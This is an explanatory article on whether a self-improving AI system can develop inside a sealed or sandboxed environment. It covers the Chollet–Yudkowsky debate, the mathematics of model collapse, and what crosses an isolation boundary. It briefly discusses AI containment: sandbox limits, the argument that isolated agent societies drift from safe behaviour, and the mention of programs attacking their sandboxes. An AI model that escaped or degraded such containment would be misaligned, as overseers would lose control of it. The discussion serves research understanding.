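# Self-improving AI in a sealed environment: whether it can develop, and what isolation guarantees

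## What it means to seal off a self-improving AI system

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of its own work. Researchers have speculated about such systems since the 1960s, and parts of the idea are now ordinary practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026. People still direct that work, which constantly receives fresh data, test results and instructions. Whether a system could keep improving without any of this is an older and less settled question. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asked whether the process could run in an isolated, "leakproofed" system or would need the internet, people or other AI systems. Yampolskiy suggested that if outside information sets the pace of improvement,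 controlling access to it might also control the pace.

### Improvement, and improvement that builds on itself

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a very large collection of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program shows the model examples, or scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make better outputs more likely. A language model learns from text to predict the next word or part of a word. With enough text and further training, it can answer questions and write computer code. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see what happened and act again.

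A change to such a system counts as an improvement only by the standard of some evaluator, such as a test suite, a human rater or a second model that assigns scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes verifiers from judges. A verifier is guaranteed not to pass a wrong answer. The standard example is a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic. A judge, such as a language model that grades essays, has no such guarantee. In nearly all the work surveyed, the evaluator is fixed and outside the system's control, so there is little evidence about systems that also rewrite their own standards.

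Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. Plenty of software changes itself without meeting that description. Yampolskiy's first example is computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection, which changes the code without improving it. Another is a program that speeds up other programs and is given its own source code as input. It might run 20% faster after the first pass and 3% faster after the second, then stop gaining anything a few passes later. It has improved itself, but it has not become better at finding improvements. Yampolskiy also excludes buying more memory, but he would count inventing a faster kind of memory.

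The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that self-improvement could go a long way in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones.

Definitions of self-improving AI differ on how much of the work the system must do alone. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says nobody has achieved this yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which the loop may run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, as long as each cycle adds to the capacity for the next. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes an expert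 working group that set out in October 2026 to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed, and soon found that its members did not mean the same thing by the term. Does the process still count if people carry out some of the steps, or if they only supply hardware or approve proposals? The disagreement matters for isolation because sealing off a system requires deciding what lies inside the seal, and if people are part of the loop, shutting them out breaks it.

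Two experiments from November 2026 differ in whether an improved model gets to write the next edit. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a language model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and the means to run itself a limited number of times. The model could not use the usual training machinery, so it wrote every new value itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This is self-improvement, but every session started again from the original weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether improvements compound. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) uses a design in which, when an edit helps on held-out problems, the edited model writes the next one.

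### Two meanings of "isolated"

Engineers who talk about isolating a program usually mean putting it in a sandbox, a technical barrier that limits what the program can reach, change or send. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a controlled environment that gives an untrusted application only the permissions it needs and usually denies it access to the file system or the network. For AI agents, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the restrictions into limits on the tools a model may use, protections that keep it from breaking into the host computer, and controls on its traffic with other systems. None of these restrictions determines what the system learns from, and a sandbox may let in data and tasks continuously.

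Writers on the limits of self-improvement often mean something else, a closed loop in which the system supplies its own data, targets and judgements and nothing independent corrects it. The opposite is grounding, which is correction from something the system does not generate itself, such as data, an experiment, the rules of a game or a proof checker. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, stress that closure in this sense has nothing to do with the absence of people. An automated laboratory that reads instruments and runs its own experiments could operate for years without human help and stay grounded. A chess program that learns from self-play (games against copies of itself) produces nearly all its own training material, but the rules of chess still determine who won.

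Papers differ on what makes a self-improving system closed. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" for any system whose changes no human reviews, which would include a theorem prover checked only by a proof checker. Zenil and colleagues would call the same prover open, because the checker can reject its derivations. Their usage is more helpful for asking whether a system can improve, since a wrong change survives when nothing can reject it, whether or not a human is watching. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, build their mathematics on a related idea. They count a group of AI agents as isolated, regardless of its network connections, when no outside standard of safe behaviour influences its next state except through what the present state already contains.

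The two kinds of isolation vary independently, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Grounded: something independent can correct the system | Closed loop: nothing independent corrects the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | A theorem prover on a locked machine, with a proof checker beside it | A language model on a locked machine that retrains on its own text and marks its own work |
| Not sandboxed | A coding agent with internet access whose programs must pass tests that other people wrote | A chatbot on the open internet that trains only on its own output and judges itself |

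People who favour sealed improvement like the example of a theorem prover best, and Schaul (2024) describes one in some detail in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. The system contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a proof checker, a stock of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas, the small intermediate results used to prove larger ones. The agent earns a point each time the checker accepts a new proof of a statement in the stock. It can also invent lemmas, prove them, store them and reuse them, so it may become able to prove more although nothing enters from outside. Schaul imagines the proved results eventually including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

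In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. It was written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The episode is strong evidence that a proof checker can serve as an anchor, but it is not evidence that a sealed system could do the same, because Claude was working with a mathematician.

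Two conditions keep the sealed prover grounded, and both are easy to lose. First, the agent must be unable to alter the checker, since a prover that can rewrite its own definition of a valid proof belongs one column to the right in the table. Second, someone must choose a worthwhile stock of conjectures before the system is sealed, because the checker tests only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important. Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of obtaining good feedback. Few other subjects have a perfect checker that can run inside a sealed system.

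The opposite case is a chatbot that can reach millions of people, read web pages and send messages. If its next version learns only from text that the present version wrote and approved, none of that contact can correct its errors. Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents that Wang and colleagues studied, comes close to this condition but doesn't fully meet it, because the people who run the agents can still step in.

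A sealed environment is stricter than an ordinary sandbox because no information leaves it, and none enters after the start. Schaul calls this a closed system, a term easily confused with "closed loop". The prover and its checker could run in a sealed environment and still be grounded, because the checker is inside the environment but outside the agent it corrects.

### What can cross the boundary

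Real systems are seldom fully open or fully sealed, so it helps to specify what crosses the boundary. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into parts that could each be inside or outside the boundary: the computing equipment, the experience that the surroundings supply, the procedure that proposes changes, and the evaluator that selects among them. Adding tasks, energy and the system's own output gives the following inputs and outputs.

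- Data. A seal stops new data from entering, but it leaves in place whatever the system carried in. A language model that has already learned from much of the written internet is a very different prisoner from a program that starts with nothing.
- Tasks. People can set the problems, or the system can invent them. Fan and colleagues supplied 3,000 practice problems; Schaul's prover would write many of its own lemmas.
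- Evaluation. This channel can be very narrow and still matter a great deal. In the sessions that produced the best edit, Fan and colleagues' software tested each proposal once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise see, and the model then submitted the edit or withdrew it. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions.
- Computing power. More of it lets a system try more changes without telling it anything about the world.
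- Energy. Every machine draws it from somewhere, and Anthropic lists electricity and chips among the things that could yet slow AI progress. A system that nobody can talk to still depends on whoever pays the power bill.
- Answers and actions. These travel outward. An answer is information that somebody reads; an action changes something directly, for example by sending a message or running a command on another computer.

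By this count, a good deal of information entered the sandbox of the model that Fan and colleagues studied. Its programming session blocked any code that used the network, started another process or loaded a model. Problems, grades and test results still came in, and the grades were based on reference answers that the model had not written. Such feedback doesn't help a system that ignores it, however. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion weights, ran 18 tests of its own edits and then submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

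A perfect seal is an idealisation, because a system is useful to its builders only if someone can read its output. In Schaul's story, an outside observer watches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and stops the system when the proof appears. The observer has to read the proof, so an output leaves the box. For this reason, the people who certified the real proof treated it with some caution. They ran their checkers on an inert export so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

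### Three claims

Arguments about sealing off AI tend to conflate three claims. Judging by the table, some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

1. A sealed system cannot develop. The reasoning is that improvement needs new information, new challenges or an independent judge, and that a sealed system soon runs out of all of them. Zenil and colleagues defend a narrower version, which applies to systems that learn only to reproduce their own output. Schaul holds that an agent in a closed system can master any ability, given informative feedback that matches what the observer wants, broad enough experience and enough computing resources.
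2. A sealed system stays as safe as it began. The intuition is that a well-behaved system will remain so if nobody can tamper with it. Wang and colleagues argue the reverse, that a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-improvement, complete isolation and unchanging safety.
3. A sealed system cannot harm anyone outside. Here the quality of the sandbox counts for more than the quality of the learning, along with what people do with the answers that come out.

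A chatbot in a closed loop might stop improving and still do damage every day because it can reach people. The theorem prover might become far more capable than anyone expected, even though only a list of proofs leaves its machine.

The evidence on whether a sealed system can develop comes from philosophical argument, mathematics, simulated evolution in artificial worlds, experiments with AI systems that learn from their own output, and the practice of AI laboratories. The evidence on safety comes from studies of how systems' behaviour shifts as they keep updating themselves, and from past attacks on sandboxes by the programs inside them.

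## The argument that intelligence grows only in contact with the world

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Good had imagined. He objected that the idea relies on a "brain in jar" that can grow arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. His reasons apply directly to an AI system in a sealed environment, which is about as close to a brain in a jar as engineers could get, although he was not writing about isolation as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted and answered the essay almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

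### Chollet's case

Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He takes this to mean that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems, such as those an octopus faces. A human brain comes with built-in expectations about its body, such as hands that grab and eyes in a moving head, and Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus on the sea floor. A human brain also needs an upbringing. Children who grow up in the wild, he writes, effectively become animals and can't acquire language afterwards. He concludes that nobody can raise an agent's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain alone, because mind, senses and surroundings have to develop together.

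Chollet then argues that people's surroundings currently hold them back. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few problems that challenged them. He thinks modern people are only somewhat better off. He adds that if brains were the limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control over their circumstances, and they mostly don't.

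The last part of the case is Chollet's claim that most human intelligence resides outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. He argues that no individual could build an advanced AI from nothing, and that civilisation does so over a very long time. He expects an AI, like a person, to be able to contribute to this shared stock but not to produce something greater than itself alone. Civilisation has been improving itself in this way for millennia, and Chollet says its progress has been roughly linear because whenever one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck. In the interview AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but denied that it typically explodes.

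The claim about bottlenecks implies a limit on how fast a self-improving system can improve. The claims about upbringing and externalised intelligence go further, implying that a mind with no world to interact with would lack most of what makes minds grow.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky knows of no major writer who thinks that problem-solving can go on independently of its surroundings. He is concerned with how wide a range of surroundings one mind can handle. People can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because it shares deep regularities with the Earth, so past experience still predicts the future there.

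He answers the no-free-lunch theorem with a coin of unknown bias. One rule for predicting the next toss always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. A second rule, Laplace's rule of succession, starts out ignorant and adjusts. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at one half before the first toss, and at 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a few hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the first rule on the coin that suits the first rule best, and it also does well on coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, and would notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. The theorem erases these differences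 because it gives patternless worlds the same weight as orderly ones. Our world is orderly, so one learner can be much more general than another without being good at everything.

Yudkowsky responds to the case of feral children by distinguishing between needing an input and getting most of one's ability from it. The visual cortex develops badly in a child who never sees light, yet the brain still contributes a great deal of specialised machinery. Evolution could rely on light and other people because both were always there. The cases therefore show that children depend on their surroundings, but not how much information those surroundings provide. An engineer need not build in the same dependence, just as engineers can use steel where evolution had only bone. I can't derive a limit on machines from these cases either, but they are a fair warning that a learner can have a capacity that never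 develops.

Everyone agrees that a learner needs some experience, but he argues that it doesn't necessarily need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go purely through self-play, surpassed all human players in three days. He also considers exceptional people weak evidence of what a much greater intelligence could do, because human brains are so alike. Nobody has ever had a brain a hundred times larger than average, and the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets was no evidence about whether humans could.

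Yudkowsky disputes the claim that surroundings are the bottleneck by imagining AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster inside a virtual world. They have computers but can do no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI research might go fifty times faster. Their world is nearly a sealed laboratory, and the guess is plausible mainly because AI researchers can check their work on a computer, for example by running a program or comparing a new training method with the old one. The same researchers would get stuck much sooner trying to develop a drug.

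Yudkowsky also rejects the premise that no single agent can get further than civilisation has. The chess computer Deep Blue is already a counterexample in chess. Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, which Yudkowsky attributes to how little information people can exchange by talking.

Chollet and Yudkowsky come closest to agreeing on the pace of science. Yudkowsky cites the growth of the world economy against the claim that progress is linear, but he broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently and suspects bureaucracy is the cause. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who liked parts of Chollet's essay, disagrees with him here and thinks science accelerates because its tools help to build better tools. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) offers better data for Chollet's side in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. After adjusting for inflation,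 US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and he thinks the difficulty lies in the problems, so artificial researchers would face it too. He also points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Sealing the system makes this worse, because any step that needs an outside measurement never finishes.

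### Whether civilisation taught itself

Yudkowsky's most important claim for a sealed system is that human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play". People developed agriculture and calculus without a more advanced teacher, so a population can rise far above its starting point without one.

Self-play in Go, however, relies on rules that the players cannot change. The physical world played that role for civilisation, since crops failed, ships sank and patients died whatever anyone believed. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, someone in 1517 who saw the plans for a modern air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People learned that by measuring gases, and it is hard to see how debate among the scholars of 1517 could have replaced the measurements.

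Civilisation is therefore good evidence that learners can go very far without outside teaching when they live in a rich world they did not make, but it is poor evidence that they can progress in a closed loop. An AI sealed inside a computer has only the environment its builders gave it. A proof checker supplies nearly everything that mathematics needs. A physics simulator can usefully show the consequences of the laws its programmers knew, but it can't reveal a law they missed.

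### The bootstrap fallacy

Long before Chollet, AI researchers had a more practical reason for doubt, as their self-improving programs kept stalling. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes how this experience became a dictum, the "bootstrap fallacy", which holds that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of the field, had already listed self-improvement as a topic. In Hall's judgement, the programs that came closest were Douglas Lenat's AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both seemed to work well and then stalled.

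Hall attributes the problem to search. When a program finds something useful, it adds it to its stock, which gives it more combinations to try next time. Unless something also narrows the search, progress slows to nothing. There is also a theoretical version of this problem. A learner must favour some explanations over others to learn at all, and a stronger preference makes it learn faster but limits what it can learn. A learner that is both practical and unlimited may therefore be impossible.

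Hall nevertheless thinks the dictum is wrong. Evolution also searches and builds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. His favourite counterexample is the scientific community. An individual scientist has a limited memory, eventually dies, and can get stuck in one way of seeing things, but a community contains people with many different preferences, and sooner or later somebody's preference fits the facts. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn, and infers that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He expects this to take time, because it would require many machines at the level of research scientists.

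The objection to Yudkowsky's civilisation applies to Hall's scientists too, since they run experiments. Hall's example of a productive maverick is Alfred Wegener, who proposed that the continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea until surveys of the ocean floor produced strong evidence for it decades later. A sealed community of artificial geologists might well have come up with Wegener's hypothesis, along with many rivals, and then had little evidence to choose between them.

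### New uses for old things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue more radically that no algorithm can discover new affordances, which even bacteria do in a modest way. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with goals, such as a step it can climb or a locked door in its way. Roli and his colleagues use the example of an engine block, which can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down paper, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. They argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another, such as cracking coconuts from holding down paper.

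They also argue that an algorithm works only with the objects, properties and operations that its design supplies, explicitly or implicitly. They compare this to a box of LEGO bricks, which allows an enormous number of constructions, all limited by how the bricks fit together, although a person can bring scissors and tape. In their view, organisms can go beyond such limits because they build and maintain themselves, so things matter to them and they can set their own goals. The authors conclude that algorithms cannot achieve true general intelligence or open-ended evolution, and they give the same explanation for why evolution simulations such as Tierra and Avida stall.

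They extend the conclusion to robots. A robot might bump into the engine block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would not know to look for those properties. If so, their argument is hardly about isolation. Chollet's reasoning suggests that opening the seal would help a stuck system, but their reasoning implies that an algorithm with cameras, arms and the freedom to go anywhere on Earth would also be stuck.

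The argument's weak point is the inference that no algorithm can find the uses because nobody can list them. A program doesn't need a list of uses if it can reason from more basic properties. Roli and colleagues grant that an algorithm could find the coconut trick if it knew that the engine block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They reply that the discovery would then not be new. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also knew those things beforehand, so by that standard the person's discovery wasn't new either.

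Other replies challenge the premises. Roli and colleagues say that nothing an AI agent does comes from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* answered that a language model's weights are such a history, since training put them there. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of thinking to be non-computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, are more sympathetic to the idea that life exceeds computation. But they note that nobody has proved that nature contains anything undecidable, because every attempted proof assumes some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision.

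Direct tests have not settled the matter. In *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023), a simulated agent works out how to make a compound tool, but its designers had told it in advance that tools differ in horizontal and vertical reach. This is the kind of predefined box that Roli and colleagues describe. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten language models about 14,000 household problems in which the usual tool is missing. On average, the models picked the intended object 51% of the time, but both the intended object and the intended part only 19% of the time. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 18%, and the best model, the much smaller Qwen3-32B, scored 26%.

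Those scores probably understate what AI can do now. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and GPT-5.2 wrote both the problems and the answer key, so a sensible alternative could count as a mistake. The key also poses a difficulty for Roli and colleagues, because it came from a catalogue of 157,000 ordinary and improvised uses for objects that GPT-5.2 had produced. They could answer that GPT-5.2 was recombining what people had written about objects, and the benchmark doesn't rule that out.

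Jaeger has kept to this position. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) emphasizes the goals that living things set for themselves, and Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) emphasizes judging which problems are worth solving. This point about choosing goals and problems is the more durable part of the argument. It also applies to Schaul's sealed theorem prover, since someone has to choose the prover's conjectures before it is sealed.

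### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that thought doesn't require a connection to the world. If it did, a sealed system would have a problem more basic than those above. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. The idea has no apparent contradiction, so he takes such a being to be possible unless someone finds a hidden feature of thought that ties it to sensing. He considers candidates such as the theories that concepts consist of sensory experience and that thinking depends on the body, and finds that they show at most that some thoughts need the senses.

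A pure thinker could do arithmetic, reason about its own existence, and use concepts such as cause, law and object. It could form abstract hypotheses about the outside world, for example that certain quantities are related by a law. It could not fully grasp redness, and it could not think about water or Barack Obama as such, because nothing would connect its thoughts to them. Language supplies much of that connection. A being that reads sentences about Obama can think about him, because he is among the causes of those sentences.

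Chalmers argues about what is possible in principle and doesn't claim that language models think. His conclusion still answers the objection that a mind in a box could have no thoughts to improve. The harder problem remains, because a pure thinker can speculate about the laws of nature but has almost nothing to check its speculations against. A language model sealed off after training would be better placed, with a large but gradually ageing record of what people had checked.

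### What recent AI systems change

Later evidence has weakened the bootstrap fallacy most. Hall considered automatic programming one of the least developed parts of AI and predicted that early human-level systems would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code. Past failures are no longer a good reason to expect failure, although Fan and colleagues' experiment left open whether such gains compound. Chollet's remark that AI systems are specialised in extremely narrow tasks was fair in 2017 but is now out of date.

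Roli and colleagues cited mathematics as a field where insight "is not algorithmic". Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out of his work with Claude, and Mint reported that two Lean groups had certified it. To keep their claim, Roli and colleagues would have to credit every insight in the proof to Alpöge. They could instead say that a theorem is never truly new because the axioms already imply it, but that would make their argument irrelevant to whether a sealed system can develop. A sealed system that could prove everything the axioms imply would have developed enormously by any ordinary standard.

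Chollet's point about externalised intelligence holds up well. Yudkowsky expected that a general AI might learn to reason from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Language models are closer to its predecessor AlphaGo, which started from a large store of human games. They start from civilisation's written record, so their successes can't show whether a mind could have done without it. They do show that much of the record fits inside a machine, so a seal need not shut it out, though it does shut out whatever civilisation learns afterwards.

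Some researchers are trying to separate what a model inherits from what it adds by restricting its training data. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, only on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, the team proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer in Alan Turing's 1936 paper. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model that had read nothing written after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

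GPT-1900 is an early attempt in this direction. It learned from text written before 1900 and then practised explaining observations that nineteenth-century physics could not, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives one version a score of 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. However, people who knew which observations had mattered supplied them to the model, and picking them out was a large part of what the original physicists did.

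Later text can also leak into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing several such models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. How well the models predicted descriptions of the events was generally consistent with their cutoff dates. Because that measure could miss leaks, the researchers also asked the models to recall each event. Recalling an event from after the cutoff reveals a leak, but failing to recall one is weak evidence against a leak unless the model reliably recalls earlier events.

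## What mathematics says about a system that learns only from itself

Models such as Talkie are one way to separate what an AI system inherits from what it adds. In theory the separation can be complete, because a mathematician can imagine a model that learns only from its own output. Zenil and colleagues calculated what happens to such a model and found nothing in the process that would make it better. Two years earlier, Schaul had argued that a closed system could improve enormously. The two papers mostly describe different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to.

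### Copying oneself

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Standard training penalises the model for each example by the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned, so a text it expected costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. Suppose that the current model, *Q*, writes all the examples for a successor, *R*, and that there is no limit on their number. The successor's average penalty is then

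*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*).

The first term is the entropy of *Q*, which measures how unpredictable its output is and does not depend on the successor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty for any difference between *R* and *Q*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of *Q*.

For example, suppose a model of coin tossing gives heads a probability of 0.7 although the real coin is fair. A successor trained on the model's simulated tosses has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss if it keeps the 0.7, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair toss. If the successor had found the true value, 0.5, its loss would be a full bit, so further training would move it back to 0.7.

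Zenil and colleagues conclude from this that self-imitation need not make a model worse, but does not steer it towards improvement either. A real successor learns from a limited number of examples and may be unable to copy its predecessor perfectly, so it will differ a little, but nothing in the training favours the differences that are improvements.

Developers usually filter a model's output before they train on it. The filter could be human raters, a proof checker or the model itself. If it keeps some texts more often than others, the best successor copies the filtered mixture, which may be much better than the unfiltered output. The improvement then comes from the filter, which Zenil and colleagues insist on counting as part of the learning system.

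In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Huang, Block and colleagues studied models that filter their own answers. Such models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Finding a model's most probable answer can be extremely hard, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model can therefore write many answers, score them and train on the best, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. In one version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer, one setting of the method squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

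Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and ten different wrong answers 6% of the time each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% raises the right answer to 82%, and a second round raises it to 99.5%. The model improves without any outside check on its answers. However, squaring would raise a wrong answer just as quickly if it were the most common one, and once one answer has nearly all the probability, further rounds change almost nothing. Huang and colleagues accept that self-improvement cannot create information the model lacks. In their view, it makes "hidden knowledge" easier to reach, which saves computation. When they had seven models choose the most probable of 50 attempts at a problem, the choice often beat the usual method of picking the most likely next word at every step.

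Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, proposed a way to measure how much such a loop still has to learn. In their set-up, a questioner invents problems and a solver answers them. The solver's most frequent answer stands in for the correct one, which amounts to a kind of sharpening. They compare the text from round *t*, with distribution *P*ₜ, with the text from the round before. If the comparison is exact, the gain is

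*D*(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*ₜ₋₁) + *H*(*P*ₜ) − *H*(*P*ₜ₋₁),

or the divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy. It is zero when a round repeats its predecessor. It can also be zero or negative when the text does change, if the change consists of becoming narrower. In one run of 15 rounds the measured gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4 before it declined.

### Losing variety by chance

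Unlimited examples are an idealisation. Zenil and colleagues also consider a system that draws *N* examples from its current distribution and uses the observed frequencies as its entire next distribution. It is as if someone drew a ball from a bag of 1,000 coloured balls, noted its colour and put it back, did this 1,000 times, and then filled a new bag with 1,000 balls to match the notes.

Variety here means the probability that two random draws from the bag show different colours. If colour *i* has share *q*ᵢ, that probability is

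*V* = 1 − Σ *q*ᵢ².

The expected variety of the next bag is

(1 − 1/*N*) × *V*.

Two draws from the new bag pick the same ball with probability 1/*N*, in which case the colours must match. Otherwise they pick two different balls, each drawn independently from the old bag, so their colours differ with the same probability as two draws from the old bag.

With *N* = 1,000 examples per generation, the system loses an average of 0.1% of its remaining variety each time. After 1,000 generations about 37% is left, and after 5,000 less than 1%. A system that drew a million examples each time would lose only about 0.1% in 1,000 generations.

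If *N* stays the same, one colour eventually takes over the whole bag, and chance alone determines which. Each colour's expected share stays constant, so a colour that starts with 10% of the balls has a 10% chance of being the last one left. Biologists call this genetic drift.

A sample that grows fast enough can limit the total loss. If the system draws 4 examples in the first generation, then 9, then 16 and so on through the square numbers, at least half of the original variety survives on average, however long the process runs. With a constant sample size, the losses keep accumulating and the average variety falls toward zero.

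Zenil and colleagues present this as a narrow result. Neural networks smooth over their examples, and developers can keep old data alongside the new, so experiments on model collapse are needed to measure how quickly real models lose variety. The formula isolates one cause of this loss. Even a flawless learner loses variety if each finite sample replaces all the data before it.

### How little correction is enough

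Now let some outside material into each generation. Suppose the next distribution is a mixture of the current one and a fixed reference distribution *P*, such as text that people wrote:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ.

The weight αₜ is the share of correction in generation *t*. Each step multiplies the remaining error, meaning the difference between *Q* and *P*, by 1 − αₜ. The error after *t* generations is therefore the initial error times the product

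(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)…(1 − αₜ₋₁).

A constant correction of 1% reduces the error to less than a hundredth of a percent of its starting size in 1,000 generations. A correction that fades away can also drive the error towards zero, if it fades slowly enough. If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error left after *t* generations is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *t*/(*t* + 1). Neighbouring terms cancel to leave 1/(*t* + 1), which goes to zero. If the weights are the squares of those fractions, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the error always remains.

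| Generations | Error left with weights 1/(*t* + 2) | Error left with weights 1/(*t* + 2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.0% |

As long as no single weight equals one, the initial error disappears exactly when the weights add up to infinity. The weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … do, but their squares add up to about 0.64, so the squared weights leave some of the error in place. Both sets of weights shrink towards zero, so the size of the latest correction does not show whether the system will recover.

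These formulas support a weaker conclusion than the popular version of the argument. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) reported on earlier work by Zenil and described collapse as the most likely outcome of self-training. That description fits the bag of balls, but not a system that keeps receiving correction, even when the correction's share of what the system learns from shrinks toward zero.

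The share of outside data can shrink toward zero while the amount grows. When the samples are also finite, Zenil and colleagues prove that the error disappears if the weights αₜ have an infinite sum and *N*ₜ × αₜ, the average number of outside examples in each generation, grows without limit. In their example, the thousandth distribution comes from about a million samples, about a thousand of them from outside, and both numbers keep rising.

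A sealed system can get this correction from a library it carried in. The library prevents drift, but in the simple model the system can at best match the library, *P*, and so discovers nothing new.

### What computation cannot add

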